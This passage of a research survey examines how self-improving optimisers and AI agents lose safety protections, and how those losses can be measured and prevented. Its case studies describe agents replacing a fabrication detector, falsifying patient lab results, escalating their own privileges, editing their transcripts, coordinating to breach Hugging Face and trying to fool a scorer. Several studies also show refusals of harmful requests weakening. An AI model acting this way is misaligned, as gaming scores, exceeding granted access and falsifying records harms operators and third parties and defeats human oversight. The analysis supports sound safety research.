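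Zhang and colleagues had instructed the agents not to change the markers. They had also hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, because agents cheated this way more often when they could read it. The researchers do not report what made them suspicious of the perfect score. But the system's archive keeps the code change behind every agent, and the change for agent 114 replaces the markers.

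This case is specification gaming because anyone who wanted fewer fabricated results would reject the score of 2.0. It is also the loss of a protection, because the edit removed the marker logging that was there to expose fabrication. The instructions forbade removing it, so the edit was a boundary violation too. Unlike deleting the permission check, which freed steps for real errands, this edit raised the score only because the detector stopped working.

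The evaluation also did not run a real tool and check that the log contained a marker, a simple test that would have caught agent 114. The edit resembles ordinary tidying, and a comment in the code describes it as a switch to a structured format, so the change alone is not enough to tell whether the model intended to defeat the detector.

### Fewer refusals without a suspicious edit

An audit of edits can also miss the loss of a protection because no single edit looks wrong. AFlow had the lowest rate of findings in the tampering audit, but Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that it could greatly reduce a system's refusals of harmful requests. They call such unintended harmful results of self-improvement "misevolution".

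Researchers used AFlow to improve a workflow for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the model. The search began with a single step that generated an answer, ran for 20 iterations and kept the workflow that scored best. They then gave the first and last workflows requests for harmful code from a separate benchmark. The refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

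The final workflow made three independent attempts at each problem and then chose among them. No refusal rule had disappeared, and choosing the best of several attempts breaks none of Wang and colleagues' obligations. But the selection step tended to choose more detailed answers. For instance, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation.

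If each attempt refused independently 36.3 per cent of the time, and the last step chose a refusal only when all three attempts refused, the workflow would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, of requests. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so the closeness to 5.6 per cent may be partly a coincidence. Still, a reasonable way to solve more programming problems can remove most refusals as a side effect. The refusals were an omitted protection, because adding harmful requests to the benchmark would have revealed their loss.

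Memory had a similar effect in SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past work and uses them on new tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with Qwen3-Coder-480B as the model. With the resulting strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, compared with 99.4 per cent without them. The model's weights had not changed, so the added text alone weakened its refusals. The comparison does not show whether other text of the same length would have had a similar effect.

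A third experiment followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds as it stored its past actions and the ratings they received. Its behaviour on test requests was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The rating measured the customer's satisfaction but not the cost to the firm, so limits on refunds were another protection that the score did not measure.

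Safety declined more gradually when models trained on tasks they had made themselves. In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues reran this training for 200 steps and tested the model on harmful requests every ten steps. Its share of safe answers tended to fall throughout, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before its training but no longer did either afterwards.

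The paper also tested agents that build tools and reuse them. Eight models behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of cases. The test had no earlier, safer version for comparison, so the result is evidence that the tools were insecure, not that optimisation removed a protection.

### A wrong label that turned a rule into a fault

In all these cases the score left something out, but a score can also reward the removal of a protection it includes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an example from several months of running prompt optimisers in production. The optimisers rewrote prompts for agents that reviewed contracts and legal compliance, and kept a rewrite if the pass rate on the training cases did not fall.

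Human reviewers had marked contract clauses as acceptable or not, and a program converted their feedback into labels. If a particular piece of text was missing from the metadata, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment explained that the clause broke the rules.

One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, but the program labelled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the judge, relying on the wrong label, counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the correct report as an error and deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt. The score rose because the agent's output now matched the label.

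The score penalised the tax rules when it should have rewarded them, which is a different fault from omitting or outweighing them. Giving tax cases more weight would therefore have increased the pressure to delete the rules, and adding more cases from the same faulty program could have done the same. The optimiser did nothing that would look like cheating, although the operator would reject the extra points as soon as somebody corrected the label.

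Over about 50 iterations, Wahi's mechanical gates rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had lowered the pass rate, and the others included prompts that told the agent to read files and prompts with too many examples. None of the checks tested for missing rules. The field report does not show how often such errors occur, because the tax case is a single incident and the test suites had only 9 to 100 cases.

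In an earlier incident in the same project, an optimiser removed even more. It was trying to bring a language model's 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to reference ratings, and one of its rewrites replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The model's answers then lacked the expected fields, and the program that read them silently filled in a 3 each time. Constant threes happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the model's original ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate accepted the rewrite. Only a human audit caught this accidental specification gaming, in which the score improved after the model had stopped doing the task.

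### Small regressions that add up

A single edit removed the tax rules, but damage can also build up over several edits that each pass a gate. *HarnessX* (2026), a paper by the Darwin Agent Team, describes a loop whose gate rejects an edit if a previously solved task now fails. Each task gets two attempts and counts as solved if either succeeds.

The team ran this loop with a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent on the telecom part of τ³-Bench, which scores long conversations by whether the agent complies with a set of rules. The loop added one reminder to the agent's instructions in each of rounds 2 to 6, and every reminder passed the gate. Compliance rose from 89.5 per cent to 100 per cent by round 4, then fell to 94.7 per cent by round 6 as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. A sixth reminder in round 7 reduced it to 80.7 per cent.

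The review model had flagged that the five earlier edits were all of the same kind, but it approved the sixth because earlier predictions about which tasks an edit would fix had mostly been right and the loop had recorded no regressions. The paper does not explain how the lack of recorded regressions fits with the fall of 5.3 points between rounds 4 and 6.

The team attributes the gate's failure to the two attempts. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, it passes at least one of two attempts with probability

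1 − (1 − *p*)²

Suppose each reminder lowers *p* by 0.05. The first takes *p* from 0.95 to 0.90 and lowers the chance of passing by 0.75 points, from 99.75 to 99 per cent. The sixth takes *p* from 0.70 to 0.65 and lowers the chance of passing by 3.25 points, from 91 to 87.75 per cent. All six reminders do equal damage to the agent, but the gate is least likely to detect the first ones because they lower the chance of passing least.

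The loop recovered by round 9, after it replaced the accumulated reminders with a structural change. Shah and Kathrotia similarly warn that instruction files collect contradictory rules when an optimiser keeps appending fixes. The decline eventually became obvious because the loop was scored on compliance. A protection that the score doesn't measure could weaken in the same way without lowering the score.

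The longest decline occurred on GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of research. With GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, the harness peaked in round 4, when it solved 73.8 per cent of the 103 questions, no better than the starting harness. After 15 rounds it solved 49.5 per cent. This 24.3-point fall is well outside the team's 8.5-point margin of error for a single round. The team attributes the decline to many small regressions that the gate could not detect one at a time, but the evidence is indirect, because the explanation assumes that no single edit caused a measurable loss.

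On SWE-bench Verified, the same model's score fell from 63.6 per cent in round 3 to 50.9 per cent in round 5. That test had only 55 tasks, so the model solved seven fewer in round 5. The same calculation gives a margin of error of about 13 points.

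## Agents that crossed limits while pursuing a scored result

A weakened harness causes harm later, when somebody uses the agent. An agent can also cross a limit directly during a task, for example by reading answers it was told not to read or entering a system it has no right to use.

Leaving a limit out of the score could contribute in two ways to agents crossing it. In reinforcement learning, a run that gets the right result by a forbidden route can earn the same reward as a run that keeps to the rules, so training may make the forbidden route more common. Training then acts like the optimisers described so far, except that it changes the model instead of the harness. During a single run after training, nothing selects among versions, but the agent has instructions and a result to reach, and it may cross the limit to reach that result.

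### An optimiser with written rules and no access controls

In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent improve a second agent that answers GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The optimiser was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the score was the second agent's accuracy. The optimiser's prompt allowed eight evaluations on the 98 training questions and prohibited looking at the 100 test questions or their answers and changing the evaluation code. The researchers deliberately did not enforce any of these rules. GPT-5.4 read the optimiser's 258 messages and flagged ten violations.

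The ten flags describe fewer than ten events. Four concern test questions that the optimiser printed together with their answers, and two of those four cover a single command and its output. The other six all refer to one overrun of the evaluation budget, which the optimiser kept mentioning. It had run two rounds of five evaluations but counted nine, because one version appeared in both rounds, and then wrote that this was "within 8 budget if we count v1 as shared".

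An extra evaluation gives the optimiser one more version to choose from, so exceeding the budget could raise its score. The printed test questions are harder to explain as an attempt to raise the score, and carelessness would explain them at least as well. The optimiser printed the first one to "check the dataset structure" while it waited for an evaluation to finish, and the judge found no stored answers in the code the optimiser wrote.

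Parts of the instructions were also confusing. They allowed eight evaluations on a validation set that did not exist. One rule permitted evaluation only on the training and validation sets, while the list of steps called for a first and a last evaluation on the test set. The optimiser seems to have counted its test evaluations towards the eight allowed for validation. But the instructions clearly banned looking at test answers, and the optimiser looked at them.

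Ursekar and colleagues conclude that written rules alone are insufficient, and one run is enough to support that. But they can't show that the score caused the violations, because they did no comparison run in which violations lowered the score.

### Targets that conflict with a rule

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, with 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one, an agent has a target of inviting 50 patients to a clinical trial, but may invite only those who meet the medical criteria. A script admits patients whose laboratory result is 10.0 or lower, and only 30 of the 55 patients qualify. One model described the other 25 results as probable data entry errors, with no evidence, and overwrote them with lower values.

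The script reads only the current patient files, so it counts invented results the same as real ones. The score therefore cannot detect falsified records unless somebody keeps a copy of the original files. This is also specification gaming, because no hospital would want the extra 25 patients. Other violations in the benchmark, such as creating dummy files to satisfy a validation script, are of the same type.

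Each scenario has two versions with the same rules, files and tools. In one, the prompt has only the target and why it matters, while in the other it has an instruction to make sure the target is reached. Language models rated the severity of every run from 0 to 5, and a run with a median rating of 3 or more counted as an intentional violation.

| Model | Violations, target mentioned | Violations, target demanded | Overall |
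|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% | 28.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5% | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
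| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% |

Demanding the target made a modest difference. In the 473 pairs where both runs were valid, agents broke the rules in 34 per cent of runs with the demand and 29 per cent of runs without it. With the demand, the rate was higher in eight models and lower in three. Since both versions name a target, the comparison cannot show how often agents would have broken the rules without one.

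The differences between models are much larger. All twelve faced the same targets and the same unscored rules, yet their violation rates ranged from zero to 63 per cent. Claude's zero comes from only 40 scenarios, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent. The setting mattered too. In two scenarios that asked for nearly the same statistical check on experimental data, 66.7 per cent of runs were violations when the agent was preparing a journal submission, but only 4.5 per cent were when it was preparing a grant renewal. Unscored rules make violations possible, but they cannot explain such large differences between models that all faced the same rules.

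Ignorance of the rules does not seem to be the main cause either. When Li and colleagues asked the models to judge their own runs afterwards, the models rated 247 of the 298 violating runs (83 per cent) as unethical. However, a model may have overlooked a violation while working and recognised it only when judging the run. No person checked the ratings, and the 40 scenarios are invented, so the rates are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real work.

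### Pressure to finish the job

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026) is a test that also varies where the agent finds the rule. In each of its 97 scenarios, set in simulated organisations, the agent can complete its task only by breaking a rule that its user has no authority to lift. For instance, a finance procedure requires two signatures before a payment, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. A program checks whether the agent touched the protected item, so no judge has to interpret the agent's motives.

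The researchers ran twelve open models with and without pressure to finish. In the pressure condition, the prompt told the agent to see the task through, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early, even if it had stopped because of the rule.

Pressure to finish raised the violation rate from 32.2 to 43.6 per cent when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7 to 8.5 per cent when the user stated it in the request. With the rule in a document and the same pressure, rates again varied widely between models, from 1.0 per cent of runs for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b.

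The rule's location affected violations more than pressure did. Without pressure, agents committed about seven times as many violations when the rule was in a document as when it was in the request, with the task and environment otherwise the same. In 98.3 per cent of the violations under pressure where the rule was in a document, its text had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample that a language model reviewed, the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87 of 98 cases. The reason agents gave most often for going ahead was the user's goal.

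Pressure also lengthened the runs, from a median of 22 tool calls to 41, which gave agents more opportunities to break a rule. But half of the violations that occurred only under pressure came before the harness had sent the agent back to work. When the harness sent agents back with a neutral notice and no instruction to finish, violations did not change significantly in 23 of 24 comparisons. The instruction to finish is therefore a more likely cause than the longer runs.

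Lee and colleagues did not train the agents or give them a score to raise, so the agents made these choices within a run. An agent that puts a user's request above a rule in a document can cross a limit even if no optimiser has selected it for doing so.

### What the Hugging Face evaluation scored

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. For that investigation, two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

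Each task in the ExploitGym evaluation gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a piece of secret data, the "flag". The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any other route, but as METR understands it, OpenAI's version checked only the flag. A correct flag is the same whichever route the agent takes, so the score could not measure whether an agent had followed this rule. For the same reason, it could not measure whether an agent had stayed inside its environment. OpenAI relied on technical barriers to keep agents inside.

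METR found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages and within hours worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. They could have submitted those flags and passed, but they held back because they wrongly believed that another model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. These findings do not fit well with the simple explanation that the agents broke out because they lost no points by doing so.

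Much of what the agents did next was an attempt to fool this imaginary check. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and METR concludes that their main motive seems to have been finding out how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions to the tasks, which METR considers less important because many of the agents were already confident that their task had no solution. According to METR, agents that knew the real scoring rule would have had much less reason to attack anyone, though they would presumably still have cheated.

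Running the check would have let the score reflect the limit on routes, but only if the transcripts were accurate. More detailed records do little to improve a score if agents can edit them. METR found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed contained commands whose recorded form or result an agent had falsified. All of these falsifications were small, obvious tests. OpenAI writes that none of the falsification attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding.

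### Broken tasks, unclear orders and helpful peers

Faults in the test environment explain much of why agents crossed limits. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible by the permitted route, which is more than the 22 per cent that remain unsolved. The difference could arise if agents passed some impossible tasks by other routes, which the scorer would have counted as successes.

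An agent given an impossible task has a reason to look for a workaround, but it could also report that the task is impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. The *Unfinished-Bench* results are consistent with this, since stopping was the only permitted outcome there too.

Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have regarded their actions as cheating. METR later read the agents' reasoning and found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. This is less clear for agents that joined late, because other agents gave them assignments that they may have taken for instructions.

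Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Of the 533 agents on the message board when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined in. METR attributes this to a belief that the research would be broadly useful and to a general inclination to help peers. The scorer marked each agent separately and gave no credit for helping, so something other than the score must have encouraged it.

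METR's conclusions depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which analysed most of the transcripts. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable to the agents.

### What training had rewarded

The explanation that limits go unscored applies most strongly to training. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that it had rewarded agents that overstepped their limits. One agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing it, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward.

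Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time directly. OpenAI says the model earned reward in cases like these, which can reinforce the behaviour.

Copying the library was specification gaming, because the task was not meant to produce a copy. The post is closer to the deleted permission check. Its final time was exactly what the task specified, and the only fault was the access the agent took to achieve this, which a reward based only on the post cannot measure.

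OpenAI reports that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack. Agents also improvised ways to communicate during training. In May, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it, and others began to find such notes and reply. OpenAI believes that the idea came from training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents helped. That could also explain why agents in July helped each other to their own detriment.

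This is the best evidence from any of the incidents that selection favoured crossing a limit, but it is incomplete. A model also becomes more capable during training, so it might probe more because it has learned how to, whether or not probing earned reward. A second training run in which such probing earned no reward would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI reports no such run, and METR's remit did not cover the causes in training.

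An agent's behaviour in a given run depends on its safeguards, prompt and harness as well as its training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models in the incident were running "under reduced safeguards". In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI replaced the brief prompts it uses for research models with the prompt and harness from one of its products. This could reduce the tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold, with no change in training.

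The comparison of model generations by Li and colleagues also suggests that training matters, but doesn't show which part of it does. The violation rate rose from 6.3 to 21.2 per cent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0 to 62.8 per cent between two versions of Grok. It fell in five of the nine families, though mostly by amounts that could be due to chance.

The causes of other incidents are harder to identify. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. To explain such a case, an investigator has to know what the agent was scored on, both in that run and in training. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In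 the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

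## Measures for keeping protections, and how well they worked

Operators would rather prevent an agent from losing a limit than investigate the loss afterwards. They can include the protection in the score or the gate, keep it where the optimiser cannot edit it, test for losses that the score misses, or discourage changes that nobody listed in advance.

| Measure | What people must know first | Main cost | Evidence |
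|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | The harm, and its price in finished tasks | Test cases that provoke the harm | Searches that used one found safer harnesses, but no test isolated the penalty |
| Hard limit | The harm, and the highest tolerable rate | More test cases, and lost improvements | Simulated loops with audits |
| Uneditable components | Which parts matter | Improvements to those parts | Simulated loops with locked safety text |
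| Held-out and capability tests | Roughly what might be lost | Extra tests for each candidate | Ten training projects, in which moderate losses passed |
| Mutation testing | Where the checks are | One test run per check, and new tests | One program, tested by its author |
| Side-effect penalties | A baseline for comparison | Extra training, and some inaction | Small simulated worlds |
| Inverse reward design | The conditions the designer had in mind | Heavy computation, and excess caution | Small simulated worlds |

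### Penalties and hard limits

A weighted penalty subtracts measured harm from measured success, while a hard limit rejects any version that does too much harm. The two give different results when a change improves the work but also increases the harm.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, use a penalty in their search for harnesses that resist attacks. In a direct attack, the user asks for something harmful. In an indirect attack, somebody hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A language model writes each candidate harness, which combines written policy with code that can block an action. The score is

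*S* = *U* − *A*

where *U* is the percentage of ordinary tasks completed and *A* is the percentage of attacks that succeed.

In one experiment, several models designed harnesses for the same finance agent. With Claude Opus 5's harness, the agent completed 29 of 30 ordinary tasks and allowed 13 of 70 attacks to succeed, scoring 78.1. With an earlier harness by Claude Opus 4.8, it completed 25 tasks and allowed 7 attacks, scoring 73.3. Four more completed tasks therefore outweighed six more successful attacks. Doubling the weight on the attack success rate, *A*, would reverse the order, giving Opus 5's harness 59.5 and Opus 4.8's 63.3. The scores would be equal at a weight of about 1.56.

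A limit of 10 per cent on successful attacks would select the second harness however many tasks the first completed. But below the limit, more successful attacks don't lower the score, so an optimiser could let their rate rise from 1 to 10 per cent to finish one more task. The measured rate is also only an estimate. Seven successes in 70 attacks have a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.9 to 19.2 per cent, so the second harness's true rate might be well over the limit.

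Neither method does much for a spare safeguard. In So and colleagues' experiments, even a heavy penalty had little effect on masked deletions.

### Why attack results alone reward refusal

If the score were based on attacks alone, the optimiser could get a perfect result by refusing every request. Li and colleagues report a similar case on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. Their adaptation of an existing defence called CaMeL and a harness from their own search both stopped every attack, so a score based on attacks alone would rate them equally. But the CaMeL adaptation completed none of the tasks, while the harness completed 75 per cent.

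Subtracting the percentage of attacks that succeed from the percentage of tasks completed removes most of the incentive to refuse everything, but not all of it. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, an undefended agent using DeepSeek V4-Pro completed 58.6 per cent of its tasks, but 62.1 per cent of attacks succeeded, which gives a score of −3.5. Refusing everything would have scored zero and so counted as an improvement. The search instead found a harness that completed 89.7 per cent of tasks and stopped every attack.

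EvoSafeHarness also gives the proposer separate results for ordinary tasks, direct attacks and indirect attacks, which show when a defence blocks legitimate work. The paper argues for this balanced feedback but has no ablation that removes it alone. The closest test adapted Meta-Harness, a general harness optimiser, to the same safety problem. The resulting harness scored 47.3 on held-out tasks, compared with 61.9 for EvoSafeHarness. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to broad refusals and to rules that matched only the wording of known attacks. But the two systems differ in several ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of balanced feedback.

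A clearer ablation removed the reviewer, a separate model instance that reads each candidate before it is scored but never sees the test tasks. The reviewer looks for rules that an attacker could evade by renaming a file or rewording a request.

| Domain | Search score, with reviewer | Search score, without | Held-out score, with reviewer | Held-out score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65 | 65 | 69.0 | 50.5 |
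| Telecom | 85 | 95 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| File system | 35 | 45 | 81.4 | 50.5 |

Without the reviewer, the search score was the same or higher, but the held-out score fell by 19.5 points on average. In telecom, the unreviewed harness had a rule that protected personal data only when the agent used tools named `query_customer` or `query_account`. In finance, an audit found no such rules in either harness, so something else caused that loss. Each figure comes from a single search. The reviewer needs a written description of what to protect, and it used about a fifth of the new tokens that the search models processed.

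The search could still delete defences. It removed a general safety policy from a telecom agent after the policy had stopped no additional attacks and had lowered task completion from 100 to 90 per cent. The reported percentages fit a sample of 10 ordinary tasks and 20 attacks, in which case the drop in completion was a single task. Li and colleagues present such deletions as a sign that the search finds compact, general rules. That may be right, but a policy that stops no additional attacks could also be a second line of defence, in which case removing it would be a masked deletion.

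Across 15 combinations of model and domain, the searches reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 50.9 to 12.6 per cent and that of indirect attacks from 40.4 to 7.4 per cent. Ordinary task completion fell by 3.3 points. Some attacks succeeded as often as before. For example, attacks that made the agent email a scam to a client worked in 9 of 15 cases both with and without the harness. The score counted these failures, but the searches found no check that distinguished the scams from legitimate email. Including a protection in the score therefore rewards finding a defence but does not ensure that the search finds one.

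### Failures that no gain can offset

*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) argues that a single weighted score could let higher accuracy compensate for an authorisation failure. Creadore's harness, Praxa, instead treats authorisation, safety and several requirements on the form and factual basis of outputs as "protected dimensions". It accepts a candidate only if the candidate has no violations in these dimensions, performs at least as well as the current version, stays within resource limits and improves at least one measured result.

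This gate has barely been tested as a protection. One early development run ended in a veto that kept the old version. But in the main comparison, both versions completed all 180 trials with no violations, so the gate had nothing to stop. An engineer had written the new version, and the optimiser never ran.

The strength of a rule requiring zero observed violations also depends on how many trials could reveal one. Only 30 of each version's 180 trials involved a language model. Even if those trials were independent, 30 without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 9.5 per cent. Limiting the plausible rate to 1 per cent would take 299 independent trials without a violation. Creadore gives this figure for errors in tool selection. A larger test of Praxa, with 420 attack and fault scenarios, is planned but has not been run.

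### Keeping protections out of reach

Another approach is to leave the score alone and restrict what the optimiser can edit. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, do this in a benchmark of how well language models improve another agent's harness. The optimiser needs broad access to diagnose failures, so it can read the validation tasks, their answers and the records of earlier runs. Several rules limit what it can do with them:

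- It can write only to the harness and a scratch folder.
- Each test run gets a read-only copy of the harness, a task without its answer and a fresh workspace.
- The scorers, the task lists and the count of evaluations stay in a separate program.
- The final test on 448 unseen tasks begins after the harness is frozen, and the optimiser receives none of its results.

These boundaries could not prevent every kind of cheating, because some tasks require web searches that might also turn up the benchmark's answers. A scanner therefore checks what the agent's tools return, and a trial with a confirmed match scores zero. A later audit of the complete records found that one of the nine optimisers, MiniMax M3, had evaded the scanner, so the researchers scored the affected trials zero as well. Huang and colleagues report no comparison run without the rules, so the number of breaches the rules prevented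 is unknown.

The rules protect the measurement, but the optimiser can change other parts of the harness. For example, it can delete the sentence in the starting prompt that tells the agent to stay inside its workspace. Deleting it would not expose other agents' workspaces, because the test environment does not make them available, with or without that instruction.

Praxa's design extends this idea to the agent's authority. Its optimiser may change how roles are grouped, what instructions they receive and how they pass work to each other, but not tools, credentials, budgets or approval rules. An agent can use a tool only if every layer, including the user, the firm and the workflow, permits it and no explicit ban applies. New instructions for a role therefore cannot give it a tool the firm has withheld. The optimiser never ran in the main comparison, so this restriction is also untested there.

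Restricting edits requires people to identify the important components in advance and rules out improvements to them, though the loss can be small. In So and colleagues' loops with model-written edits, the gate that froze all the safety text still had the highest success rate.

### Why fixed text does not fix behaviour

Locking an instruction preserves its wording, but its effect still depends on the model that reads it. Li and colleagues compare two agents that received the same hidden instruction to copy a file into a concealed folder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely complied, so its harness needed only a reminder about untrusted material and two checks by another copy of the model. GLM-5 complied more often, and its harness added code that blocked dangerous commands and access to hidden locations and secret files, whatever the model decided. Locking the reminder alone would have protected GLM-5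 much less than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Other text can also work against a locked rule, as GEPA's rewritten notes did, and AFlow reduced refusals without deleting any rule.

Code has a similar problem, because a check works only if the program runs it at the right time. One telecom harness limited how many changes an agent could make, but it updated the count after each change. When the agent sent many changes at once, each passed the check before the count rose. The search fixed this by updating the count before each change, which would have been impossible if the original check had been locked. In one attack, the new version allowed 8 changes and blocked 12.

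An operator who locks a protection therefore still has to test the complete agent after other parts change.

### Held-out tests and capability tests

Held-out tests can show that an improvement does not extend beyond the benchmark, and capability tests check for damage to other abilities. Anthropic's August 2026 project on automated alignment researchers used both. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents devise training methods to correct ten faults in smaller models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests and disclosure of private information.

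Here the score measured safety, and general ability was at risk because the score left it out. For each fault, the agents tried to improve three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

*c* = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these values. It is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, however much the others improve. High values on some benchmarks can still offset a low value on another if that value is above zero. For example, values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 give a geometric mean of 0.201, slightly more than three values of 0.2.

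A separate evaluator tested the trained models, so the agents never handled the test questions. The operating system blocked the agents' access to the held-out data. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a held-out benchmark that the agents did not know about. Methods developed on only one benchmark did not generalise in this way, which supports developing methods on several.

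The researchers then used the held-out results to choose which methods to test further. Those results were no longer an independent test of the chosen methods, so they did the final check with Petri, an automated audit that invents new conversations. The chosen methods did better than the original models in almost all of these audits.

The gate tested general ability with 300 exam questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions. These tests took only minutes for each candidate. The gate rejected a candidate if its 95 per cent confidence interval on any of the three tests fell entirely below the original model's interval.

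The reported models scored lower on IFEval for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The gate accepted these losses because it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate can rule out a collapse but cannot show that ability is unchanged.

Any one of these losses could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for ten falls in ten comparisons. If rises and falls were equally likely and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in a thousand times. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because several faults used the same original model. The pattern still fits the theory about attributes that a score leaves out, except that here the score measures safety and leaves out usefulness.

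The gate would be more sensitive if it tested the difference between scores directly instead of requiring their intervals to separate. If each interval extends 6 points either side of its estimate, the intervals separate only after a fall of 12 points. A direct test would detect a fall of about 8.5 points with the same data. Detecting a 3-point fall by requiring the intervals to separate would take about 16 times as many questions.

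This gate accepts a model unless the data show that it has become worse. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof and accepts a model only if the data rule out a loss larger than a chosen margin. Such a test would have stopped many of these models, but it would also reject harmless changes when the sample is small.

The gate compares every candidate with the original model, which limits the total loss. If it compared each version with the one before it, a series of 5-point losses could pass one at a time.

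In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The gates rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten faults, increased unnecessary refusals or made the model more aware of being tested. The best method scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The gates limited only the side effects that the researchers had named.

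A monitor and a second review confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to try to get a better result by chance. No attempt to copy the benchmark's format or mislead the reviewer reached the top three, but one rerun did, so separating the evaluator from the optimiser does not stop the optimiser from benefiting from noise.

### Deleting checks on purpose

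Mutation testing is a way to look for gaps in a program's tests by deliberately damaging the program. Someone deletes a check and runs the tests. If every test still passes, the tests can't detect the loss of that check.

*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) applied this method to a program that verifies packages of evidence. The program recalculates the headline figures from the files in a package and rejects any that do not match. An outside engineer had got false figures accepted by replacing an evidence file with the word "null", which left the program with nothing to compare and so no mismatch to find.

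After fixing this fault, Hill deleted the program's refusal statements one at a time. For 75 of the 112 deletions, every test still passed. A set of 16 tampered packages, made to show that the program could refuse bad evidence, detected only 10 of the deletions.

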